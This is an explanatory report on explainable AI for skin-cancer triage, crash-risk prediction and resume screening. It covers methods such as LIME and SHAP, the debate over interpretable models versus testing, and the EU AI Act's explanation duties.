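# Explaining opaque predictions in cancer diagnosis, road-crash risk and resume screening

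## Three kinds of prediction and the explanations offered for them

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of computer science that develops methods for explaining why a computer model made a particular prediction. These models learn from past cases. For example, a training program can take thousands of photographs of moles labeled with their diagnoses and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match those diagnoses. The model can then label new photographs. Many such models predict well, but nobody, including their makers, can say how they get from a particular photograph to an answer. Hospitals, highway patrols and employers now use them to help decide who should see a dermatologist, where to send a patrol car and whom to interview. Advocates of explanations expect them to help dermatologists, troopers and recruiters make better decisions, especially when the model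 is wrong and someone needs to notice the error.

### A mole, a stretch of road and a resume

Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), made by Skin Analytics, sorts suspicious skin lesions for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, describes the procedure. After a family doctor refers a patient for urgent suspected cancer, a staff member photographs the lesion using a smartphone and a magnifying lens made for skin. The model returns one of seven labels: benign, one of the three major skin cancers (basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and melanoma), actinic keratosis, intra-epidermal carcinoma or atypical nevus. If a lesion has features of more than one type,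 the model gives it the more severe label. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign leaves the urgent pathway with the result and safety advice. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case online and decides what to do next.

If the model wrongly labels a lesion benign, a cancer can be missed or diagnosed late, while a wrong label of melanoma can lead to an unnecessary biopsy and takes up a dermatologist's time while people with other painful skin conditions wait. NICE says only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so most of the model's work is clearing people who do not have it. The guidance allows the model to be used for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, and NICE left its recommendations unchanged at its last review, in March 2026.

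DERM can run with or without a clinician checking its benign labels. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider such a check, called a "second read", when they first introduce the tool, and to carry one out throughout the three years for patients with black or brown skin. Without a second read, no clinician looks at a lesion labelled benign before the patient is discharged, so an explanation written for clinicians cannot help a patient whose cancer the model has missed. Models that read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, also assess images for signs of cancer, usually for a radiologist to act on.

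Tennessee has used a crash-risk model called CRASH since late 2013. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Crash Prediction Model for Tennessee Showed Response Time Savings* (2025), it combines past crashes with weather records, traffic data and a calendar of holidays, festivals and sporting events. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Troopers use big data to predict crash sites* (2017) also lists traffic citations. The model produces a map showing the risk of a serious or fatal crash in each 42-square-mile block for each four-hour period. For example, the commander of the highway patrol told Government Technology that a captain might see a 68% probability of a serious crash in one block between 6 and 10 p.m. According to the Tennessee Highway Patrol (2017), troopers and sheriff's deputies patrol the places and hours with the highest predicted risk. Supervisors also plan the coming week's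 shifts around these predictions.

If the model underestimates the risk in a block, people who crash there may wait longer for help. If it overestimates the risk, the patrol wastes hours, and drivers there face more traffic stops than the danger warrants.

Other crash models are meant for road planners and drivers. StreetVision, made by Cambridge Mobile Telematics, combines government crash records with data from drivers' phones that indicate hard braking, speeding and distraction. Streetsblog USA's *Can This Tool Predict Where Your City's Next Car Crash Will Happen?* (2026), which relies largely on the company's own claims, reports that state transport departments use StreetVision to choose sites for roundabouts and speed cameras. A wrong estimate can leave a roundabout in the wrong place for decades. The partners in ROAD4SAFE, a European project that began in October 2026, want to combine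 data from connected vehicles, road sensors, weather and past crashes in real time so that drivers can act before a crash happens, according to idw's *Verkehrsunfallrisiken mit Künstlicher Intelligenz vorhersagen und damit Unfälle verhindern* (2026).

For hiring, the clearest public information comes from vendors' advertising. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, examined advertised dashboards for personnel software and rebuilt part of one. This dashboard ranks job applicants and gives each a letter grade and a "skill match". A human resources (HR) manager, often without technical training, works from the ranked list. In the advertised example, the top applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the people ranked below, and the dashboard showed no reason for this. The ranking could have reflected a sensible weighing of other qualities or an error.

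A wrong ranking can deprive a suitable applicant of an interview and the employer of a good hire, and it can break anti-discrimination law. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that screened applicants at St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. The application data did not record ethnicity, but the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. It made women and ethnic minorities less likely to get an interview.

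The three settings also differ in how errors are discovered. A biopsy shows whether a flagged mole was cancer, but a missed melanoma may not be found until months later. A crash in a block predicted to be safe is recorded the same day. A night without crashes in a block predicted to be dangerous proves little, because the patrol may have prevented a crash. Employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

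### Why users cannot follow a model

A model is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. These two causes need different remedies.

Complexity is the usual obstacle to explaining predictions from images. A neural network computes its answer from an enormous number of internal weights. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) points out that these weights are often abstract and have no counterpart in the real world. No single weight stands for "ragged edge" or "uneven color", so even if the company published them all, they would not help a dermatologist or most engineers understand the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that even experts struggle to interpret such networks,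 as well as ensembles, which combine the answers of many models.

A secret model may be quite simple. A recruiter could pay for a tool that ranks applicants by a short formula and still not know the formula. The vendor could explain such a tool by disclosing the formula, without any special explanation method. Kalff and Simbeck suspect that the lack of explanations in the dashboards they examined is often a deliberate design choice.

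A user's lack of training has a similar effect even where the model is simple and public. A statistician can read a regression formula at a glance, but a trooper or an HR manager may get nothing from it. Guidotti and colleagues say that whether an explanation is understandable depends partly on the user's expertise and available time, and they recommend something simple where the user must act quickly. A dermatologist reviewing a photograph can study an explanation for a minute or two, while a driver who gets a warning on a wet bend doesn't have that time.

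In practice the obstacles overlap. DERM is a commercial product and probably a complex one, since its name includes the words "deep ensemble". Tennessee's agencies developed CRASH with a university and off-the-shelf statistical software, so secrecy is less of an issue, but the trooper in the car still has only a map. The recruiter may face complexity, secrecy and a lack of training at once.

### Forms of explanation

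An interpretable model is simple enough for its users to read directly. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, sets of if-then rules and linear formulas as the recognized kinds. For example, a highway patrol could give a stretch of road one point for darkness, one for rain and one for a speed limit above 60 miles an hour, and send a car wherever the total reaches two. Anyone who knows the rule can check every prediction by hand and needs no separate explanation.

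Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method applied after the model has made its prediction. They leave the opaque model in place, and researchers dispute whether that is acceptable where an interpretable model could make the prediction instead. Some are global and describe the model's behavior as a whole, like the "ranking criteria" that Kalff and Simbeck added to their rebuilt dashboard. Most are local and explain the prediction for one mole, one road or one applicant.

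Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. For an applicant with a score of 78, it might add 12 points for payroll experience and 5 for fluent German, and deduct 4 for a gap between jobs. One widely used method, LIME, makes small changes to the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that if the formula is linear, its coefficients serve as the shares. The formula holds only for cases very similar to the original.

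A heat map, sometimes called a saliency map, colors the regions of an image that are said to have influenced the prediction most. LIME can produce one by dividing a photograph into patches, replacing some of them with the average color of their surroundings, and recording how much the prediction changes. For a photograph of a mole, the map might show red along the lower left edge. A dermatologist then knows where to look but not what was wrong there, since the same red area could indicate an irregular outline, a dark pigment or a hair lying across the skin.

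An example-based explanation shows similar past cases or typical examples of the predicted class. A radiologist might see the new mammogram next to three earlier ones that the model processes similarly, each with its biopsy result. The radiologist can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant.

Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to differ for the prediction to change. Kalff and Simbeck labeled theirs "What if?" to suit readers without a technical background. For example, a recruiter could learn that an applicant ranked ninth would have ranked third with two more years of logistics experience. This shows one point at which the model's output changes, but it may omit everything else that went into the ranking.

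A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary language. It usually comes from a language model, a program that generates text. For the same applicant, it might read, "Solid warehouse background, but little evidence of managing a team." This form is the easiest to read but may be the hardest to check, because a statement can be true of the resume even if it describes something that did not affect the rank.

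### The Shapley calculation behind SHAP

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, is a feature-attribution method that averages an input's contribution over all orders in which inputs could be added. The averaging comes from cooperative game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley had used it to divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

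An invented crash model has two inputs, darkness and rain. For some stretch of road, it predicts a crash risk of 2% on a dry day, 3% on a dry night, 4% on a rainy day and 9% on a rainy night. With the dry day as the baseline, the risk on a rainy night is 7 percentage points higher, and the task is to divide those points between darkness and rain. How much each input adds depends on which is added first.

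| Order | Night adds | Rain adds |
|---|---|---|
| Night, then rain | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Rain, then night | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 3 | 4 |

Night gets 3 points and rain gets 4, which together make up the 7-point rise. Night alone adds 1 point and rain alone adds 2. The other 4 points arise only when night and rain are combined, and the Shapley calculation divides them equally between the two.

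With more inputs the rule is the same. In the notation of Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, the share of input *i* among *N* inputs is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{S} |S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *S* runs over every group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The factorials count the orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Twenty inputs make more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample or exploits the structure of the particular model.

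Lundberg and Lee defend the Shapley division by proving that it is the only one that meets three conditions. The shares and the baseline must add up to the prediction, an input absent from the case must get nothing, and an input's share must never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. But the proof assumes a rule for what "absent" means, and there is more than one such rule.

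In the example, leaving out rain meant a dry road. SHAP normally starts from the model's average prediction over many cases and handles a missing input by averaging too. Suppose the air temperature is known to be 30 degrees Celsius but the state of the road surface is missing. SHAP can average over surfaces recorded on similarly hot days (the conditional version) or over all recorded surfaces (the interventional version). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, and urges researchers to state which one they have computed. Kumar and colleagues criticize both versions. The interventional version feeds the model impossible cases, such as ice at 30 degrees, and the model's outputs for those cases affect the explanation. The conditional version can assign importance to an input that the model never uses, merely because it is correlated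 with one that the model does use.

They also show that duplicate inputs distort the conditional version. If the crash model is given a third column, "sun below the horizon", which always agrees with "night", its predictions stay the same. But there are now six possible orders, and in four of them rain comes after at least one of the two night columns and is credited with 6 points. Rain's share rises from 4 to about 4.7, while the two night columns get about 1.2 each, or 2.3 together, down from 3 for night alone. A road engineer comparing the two printouts would think that rain had become more important.

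Even with only two inputs, a road authority cannot learn from the shares how much street lamps would cut the risk, which is most likely what it wants to know. In the model, changing night to day lowers the prediction by 5 points on a rainy road (from 9% to 4%) and by 1 point on a dry road (from 3% to 2%). Night's share of 3 points is the average of these two changes, but the authority may misread it as the reduction that street lamps would bring.

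Street lamps would also leave other night-time risks in place. Drivers at 2 a.m. are more likely to be tired or drunk, and emptier roads encourage speeding. The model has only one input, darkness, for all of these conditions, and it learned only that crashes and darkness go together. Lamps might remove most of the extra risk or hardly any of it. Finding out would require comparing crashes before and after lighting was installed, preferably alongside crashes on similar unlit roads. Burkart and Huber observe that lists of important inputs convey a sense of causality to readers, and here that sense would be mistaken. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

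### Faithfulness and reliance

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually used. A mole classifier might learn to look for rulers because doctors tended to place them beside worrying lesions in its training photographs. The ruler would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. A faithful heat map would highlight the ruler and alert the dermatologist, even though an unfaithful one that highlighted the edge of the mole would look more sensible.

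Guidotti and colleagues use a related term, fidelity, for how accurately a simple stand-in model reproduces the opaque model's outputs. High fidelity is some evidence of faithfulness but does not establish it. If rulers appeared beside all the ragged-edged lesions and no others, a stand-in that relied on edges would match the ruler-based classifier on every photograph, but its explanation would be wrong each time.

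Reliance is how far a person's decision moves toward the model's advice. If a recruiter would have given an applicant 40 points out of 100, sees that the tool gives 80, and settles on 60, he has moved halfway. Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. The two can differ, as when a recruiter says he distrusts the ranking but, short of time, calls the first five names on it.

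Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. A dermatologist over-relies by deciding against a planned biopsy because the model wrongly labeled the mole benign, and under-relies by dismissing a melanoma that the model correctly flagged.

An explanation that merely makes people follow the model more often will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. Suppose a dermatologist working alone is right about 80 lesions in 100 and the model is right about 90. The dermatologist could get 90 right by always deferring to the model, without reading any explanations. To do better, the dermatologist has to overrule the model in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps tell those cases apart.

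## Reasons for requiring an explanation, and the case for testing instead

A dermatologist, a road engineer and a rejected job applicant want different things from an explanation, so what satisfies one may be useless to the others. Some doctors and philosophers doubt that anyone should require explanations, and would rather make developers prove that a model's predictions are accurate.

### Five purposes of an explanation

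An explanation can help a user catch a wrong prediction. This matters most in cancer diagnosis, where a wrong prediction can kill the patient and may go unnoticed for months. If a heat map is red over a hair and blank over the mole, the dermatologist has a reason to distrust the prediction and look again.

On the roads, the more pressing need is to choose what to do about a risk. A patrol captain can send a car to a dangerous block without knowing why it is dangerous, but an engineer choosing between street lamps, a lower speed limit and a better surface has to know which would prevent crashes. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each input like a medical treatment and estimate its average effect on the model's output. Like Shapley shares, these effects describe the model and cannot be used to predict how street lamps would affect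 crashes.

Doctors also have to justify their decisions to patients, who must agree to a biopsy or an operation. Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, expect that doctors will one day have a duty to follow systems more accurate than themselves. Those doctors would have little to tell their patients, because they could not meaningfully understand how the systems reach their answers. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) recommends that doctors at least be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they and their patients can make an informed choice.

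Explanations that let people contest a decision are most needed in hiring. An applicant can dispute a ranking only if she knows what to dispute, for example that the software missed two years of experience because of her resume's layout. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* lists three things an explanation might cover, any one of which would be enough: the main factors, the factors that decided the result, or the reasons for diverging results. Applicants would probably ask about the last of these, since they compare themselves with whoever got the interview, but the law may not entitle them to an answer.

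Auditing for bias also matters most in hiring, as the St George's program showed. An auditor needs patterns across thousands of applicants, so an explanation of one person's score is of little use. Some of this work requires no explanation, because anyone with the records can compare how often the software recommends men and women. If the auditor finds a gap, an explanation of the whole model can help identify its source, such as the use of surnames at St George's.

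### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy for opaque models. She reasons that if an explanation matched an opaque model completely, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the opaque one. So a post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell whether it is wrong in the case at hand. Rudin considers that unacceptable when the stakes are high. She also claims that for most such decisions, someone who tries can build an interpretable model that predicts equally well. If she is right on both counts, using an opaque model with an explanation attached is an avoidable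 risk.

Rudin's main example of an explanation that matches a model's predictions but not its computation is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the score with a linear formula that included race, and alleged that the score depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs that correlate with race. In that case, an explanation based on race would predict the score fairly well but misdescribe how COMPAS computes it.

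She also points to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, chance of containing at least one mistake. A short rule has fewer entries to mistype, and it lets users combine the prediction with other information they have. A judge who could read the COMPAS formula would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. A dermatologist who could read a skin model's formula would see whether it already includes a family history of melanoma.

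Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder alternative would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. She expects resistance because a company can't easily charge for each use of a rule that fits on an index card.

Rudin's critics accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that every technology fails in some ways and that people can still benefit from it if they know how it fails. They note that researchers often misuse p-values and that nobody takes this as a reason to give up significance testing. This reply works better for an auditor, who may learn something from 10,000 explanations even if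 1,000 are wrong, than for a dermatologist, who has one explanation for one patient. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) supports Rudin, finding that post-hoc explanations in cancer imaging are unstable and match the underlying model only to a limited degree. Cinà and colleagues themselves advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible.

A more awkward objection is that a readable model may distract its users from the case in front of them. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi cited an experiment in which participants saw either a model with its formula or one that gave no reasons. Those who saw the formula were less likely to catch obvious errors. The task was estimating apartment prices, so the result may not carry over to doctors.

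### Accuracy on tables, images and free text

Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not lose accuracy is strongest for tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful entries such as age, rainfall or number of past crashes. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to COMPAS's. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

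This result is weaker than it looks because COMPAS does not represent the best opaque models. Experts designed it from surveys, without standard machine-learning methods. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO gives a better comparison. The organizers told entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize. In her team's earlier project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

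Rudin also offers a conjecture about why such ties might be common. Many different models often fit a limited set of records about equally well. If this group of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

The crash models in the previous section use mostly tabular data, so a highway patrol has good reason to try a short formula before it buys an opaque model. A small loss of accuracy may still matter where many people are affected. Among 10,000 patients, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more wrong answers.

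The evidence is thinner for images. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) suggests that medical devices often use opaque models because developers think these perform better on tasks with very many inputs, such as image recognition and genetic prediction. Rudin's counterexample is a neural network that she and her colleagues trained to recognize bird species. During training, the network picks out typical parts of each species, such as the head of a blue jay. Given a new photograph, it looks for similar parts, weights the similarities and adds them up to choose a species. These comparisons produce the prediction, so it needs no separate explanation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones her colleagues derived them from.

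Such a network is only partly readable, however, because it learns its own measure of similarity. A user can see that it matched two patches of feathers but not what made them similar by that measure. A dermatologist would have the same difficulty with two patches of brown skin. The network's equal accuracy on birds also may not carry over to melanomas.

Rudin offers no direct comparison for free text, which is how most resumes arrive. Her nearest example is again the electrical grid, where the records included repair notes in ordinary language. Her team turned the messy records into meaningful features, and the most accurate models they found were short ones built on those features. An employer could extract years of experience and licenses held from each resume and apply a published points rule. The rule would leave out anything in the resume that nobody thought to extract, and if a language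 model did the extracting, part of the process would remain opaque.

All of Rudin's comparisons date from 2019 or earlier. Developers have since built far stronger opaque models for images and text, so earlier findings that simple models performed as well in those fields are little evidence about the tools now on sale. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues still argued that simple models can match complex ones if the data are carefully prepared, and cited a stroke-prediction model that did so. They conceded that simpler models sometimes perform worse, and would decide case by case whether the loss in performance is acceptable.

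### The case for testing instead

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilize mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. They have also trusted explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumor. They believed that taking out as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually proved them wrong.

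Opponents of an explanation requirement argue that doctors should judge a model as they judge a drug, by whether it works. Cinà and colleagues, who reject this view, summarize it as the claim that explainability is secondary once a trial has shown that a tool is effective. Opponents also argue that explainable models are often less accurate. If so, a hospital that insists on an explainable model will miss cancers that an opaque one would have found. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, philosophers who defend interpretable models in medicine, report that their opponents call the preference for such models a possible "lethal prejudice".

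A well-known model of pneumonia deaths illustrates the disagreement. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. The researchers preferred a more transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. Defenders of testing reply that the opaque model was right about who dies under normal hospital practice. They say the danger was in using it to decide who needs intensive care, because nobody had tested it for that task. They want regulators to approve each model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Approval would follow trials that compare the model with existing care on varied groups of patients. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy as their patients and practices changed.

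Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think current post-hoc explanations are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when applied to individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues restate their reasoning, a clinician often can't judge whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, so she falls back on intuition. If a heat map is red over a mole, for example, a dermatologist assumes the model used the ragged edge she sees. Ghassemi and colleagues would therefore rely on thorough testing across many populations, though they accept that explanations can be informative about a model's general behavior.

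Babic and colleagues add that the opaque model still makes the decision, regardless of the explanation. They call what the reader gains from it "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

Cinà and colleagues answer that a model can be both tested and explained. Trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results go out of date. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something medically absurd, the developer can drop the model before anyone pays for a trial. They also dispute the comparison with drugs, and think a diagnostic model is more like an X-ray machine. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to understand and control.

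They disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues, pointing out that heat maps are hard to interpret largely because they explain images. A pixel means nothing on its own, so nobody knows what the model recognized in the highlighted area. Body mass index and blood glucose do have meanings, so a doctor who learns that they drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. By the same reasoning, feature attributions for a crash model should be easier to judge than a heat map of a mole. However, *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians too may mistake such correlations for causes.

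Testing also doesn't serve some of the five purposes. A trial might show that a model is right about 95 lesions in 100 without showing which five it gets wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for dark skin or for rare cancers can show where errors are more likely, and Ghassemi said in her talk that doctors need this kind of warning. But an accuracy figure doesn't give a rejected job applicant any reasons to contest.

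In hiring, even accuracy is hard to measure. The argument from aspirin assumes that someone can observe whether the patient's pain went away. To test a ranking equally well, an employer would have to hire some of the lowest-ranked applicants and see how they did.

### Explanations that let the user verify an answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) explains why so many experiments with explanations had disappointed. Their standard is demanding, since it requires a person working with a model to do better than either would alone. They argue that an explanation helps meet that standard only insofar as the person can use it to verify the model's answer.

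In their example, a model predicts that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the prediction or solve the maze. If the model draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. Checking is much faster than solving, so the user can accept the good answers quickly and spend time on the bad ones, even if the model is less accurate than the user. But a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them proves little, since the user would need the shortest path to each.

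Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. An attribution may seem plausible even when the prediction is wrong, as when a model labels a harmless mole a melanoma because of an irregular edge. It may also be a bad reason for a correct prediction, and a user who rejects the reason may reject the prediction too. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to assess the case from scratch.

Fok and Weld collected results for 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the model's answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and the model together failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did beat it, but they also did so when the person saw only the model's answer and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation did allow verification, the person and the model together did better than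 either alone.

The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were available. Four of the five successes involved answering questions, and the other was a maze task. Readers can often settle such questions by checking the source of the answer. For example, a reader who sees Einstein's birthplace stated in a reliable encyclopedia needs no further evidence.

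An explanation seldom lets people fully verify a prediction about cancer, road crashes or job applicants. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram and may recognize a tumor that she had overlooked. This partly verifies the prediction, but only a biopsy can establish whether the spot is cancer. A recruiter can check in seconds that a resume lists no forklift license, which confirms a reason for the low score but not that the applicant would be bad at the job. A trooper cannot verify a crash forecast when reading it, because the crash has not happened and whether it does depends partly on chance.

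Fok and Weld think an explanation can help even if it only partly verifies an answer. They expect that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still save enough effort to be useful, and by that standard the radiologist's marked spot may be worth having. They also disagree with Rudin about faithfulness. For a single decision, they say, whether the user can check the answer with the explanation matters more than whether the explanation describes the model's calculation. A written explanation that points a dermatologist to a real sign of melanoma could be useful even if the model never used that sign, but it would be useless or even harmful to someone auditing the model for bias. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and think explanations may be more useful for audits and for finding faults during development.

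### Team accuracy

How much an explanation helps depends on its effect when the model is right, its effect when the model is wrong, and how often each happens. The accuracy of a person working with a model is

$$\text{team accuracy} = p \times a + (1-p) \times r$$

where *p* is the share of cases in which the model's advice is right, *a* is the user's accuracy when the advice is right, and *r* is the user's accuracy when it is wrong. A user who always follows the model has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the model.

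Suppose that, without an explanation, doctors are right in 90% of the cases where the model is right (*a* = 0.90) and in 40% of the cases where it is wrong (*r* = 0.40). Suppose also that an explanation makes the model more persuasive, which raises *a* to 0.95 and lowers *r* to 0.30.

| Share of right advice (*p*) | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80 | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82 |
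| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70 | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69 |

The same explanation helps with the better model and hurts with the worse one. It raises accuracy by 0.05 when the advice is right and lowers it by 0.10 when the advice is wrong, so the effects cancel when 0.05*p* = 0.10(1 − *p*), or *p* = 2/3. An explanation that allowed verification could raise both *a* and *r*, and would then help at any value of *p*. Fok and Weld imagine a model that is right only 10% of the time, with explanations so good that users always know when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach an accuracy of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 with this model.

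*p* may differ greatly between an experiment and a clinic. Researchers studying over-reliance need plenty of wrong advice, so they may plant it in half the cases. At *p* = 0.5, the persuasive explanation above would lower accuracy from 0.65 to 0.625. In a clinic whose model is right 90% of the time, it would raise accuracy from 0.85 to 0.885, if doctors behaved the same way there. An experiment is therefore much more informative if it reports *a* and *r* separately.

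A low *r* does not always mean that users were careless. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and uses a model that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is sensible to follow the model, even though doing so will occasionally cause an error that an experimenter would record as over-reliance.

The formula also weights all errors equally, although a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If the extra errors an explanation causes are mostly missed cancers, it may do harm even where overall accuracy improves. An average can also hide harm to some patients. If a skin model is right for 80% of patients with light skin and 60% of those with dark skin, and doctors respond to its explanations as in the table, the explanations would improve diagnosis for the first group and worsen it for the second.

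## What the law requires to be explained

Most legal duties to explain a prediction fall on a model's developers, who must tell users how to interpret its output, and on those users, who must explain their decisions to the people affected. The European Union has general rules for both groups, but neither set covers cancer diagnosis, road safety and hiring equally. In the United States, the duties depend on the field and, for hiring, on the state or city.

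### Developers and users under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and the management of road traffic. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale.

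Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organization using it (the "deployer" in the act) to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The developer's instructions to the deployer must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output. A vendor could argue from the words "where applicable" that a system without such features doesn't need them. The article does not prescribe a heat map, a list of feature attributions or any other form of explanation.

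Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer using a resume-ranking tool must also tell applicants that it uses one.

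These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed all three articles without changing their wording. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) says they will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028. Hiring tools and road-traffic safety components fall under the earlier date, and medical devices under the later one. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the Omnibus took machinery out of the high-risk regime but kept medical devices in it.

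Medical devices may still face lighter requirements. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission can then limit several of the act's requirements for those products, including those in Articles 13 and 14, provided overall protection does not fall. It cannot use this power to limit a hospital's duties under Article 26.

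Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the act will cover a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a ranking tool bought in 2026 without receiving the information that Article 13 requires. However, vendors update such tools often, and a court may have to decide which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which would include a high-risk crash model made for a state road agency.

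### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if a deployer made the decision on the basis of the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

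The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure, including road traffic. Its coverage therefore differs sharply across the three settings.

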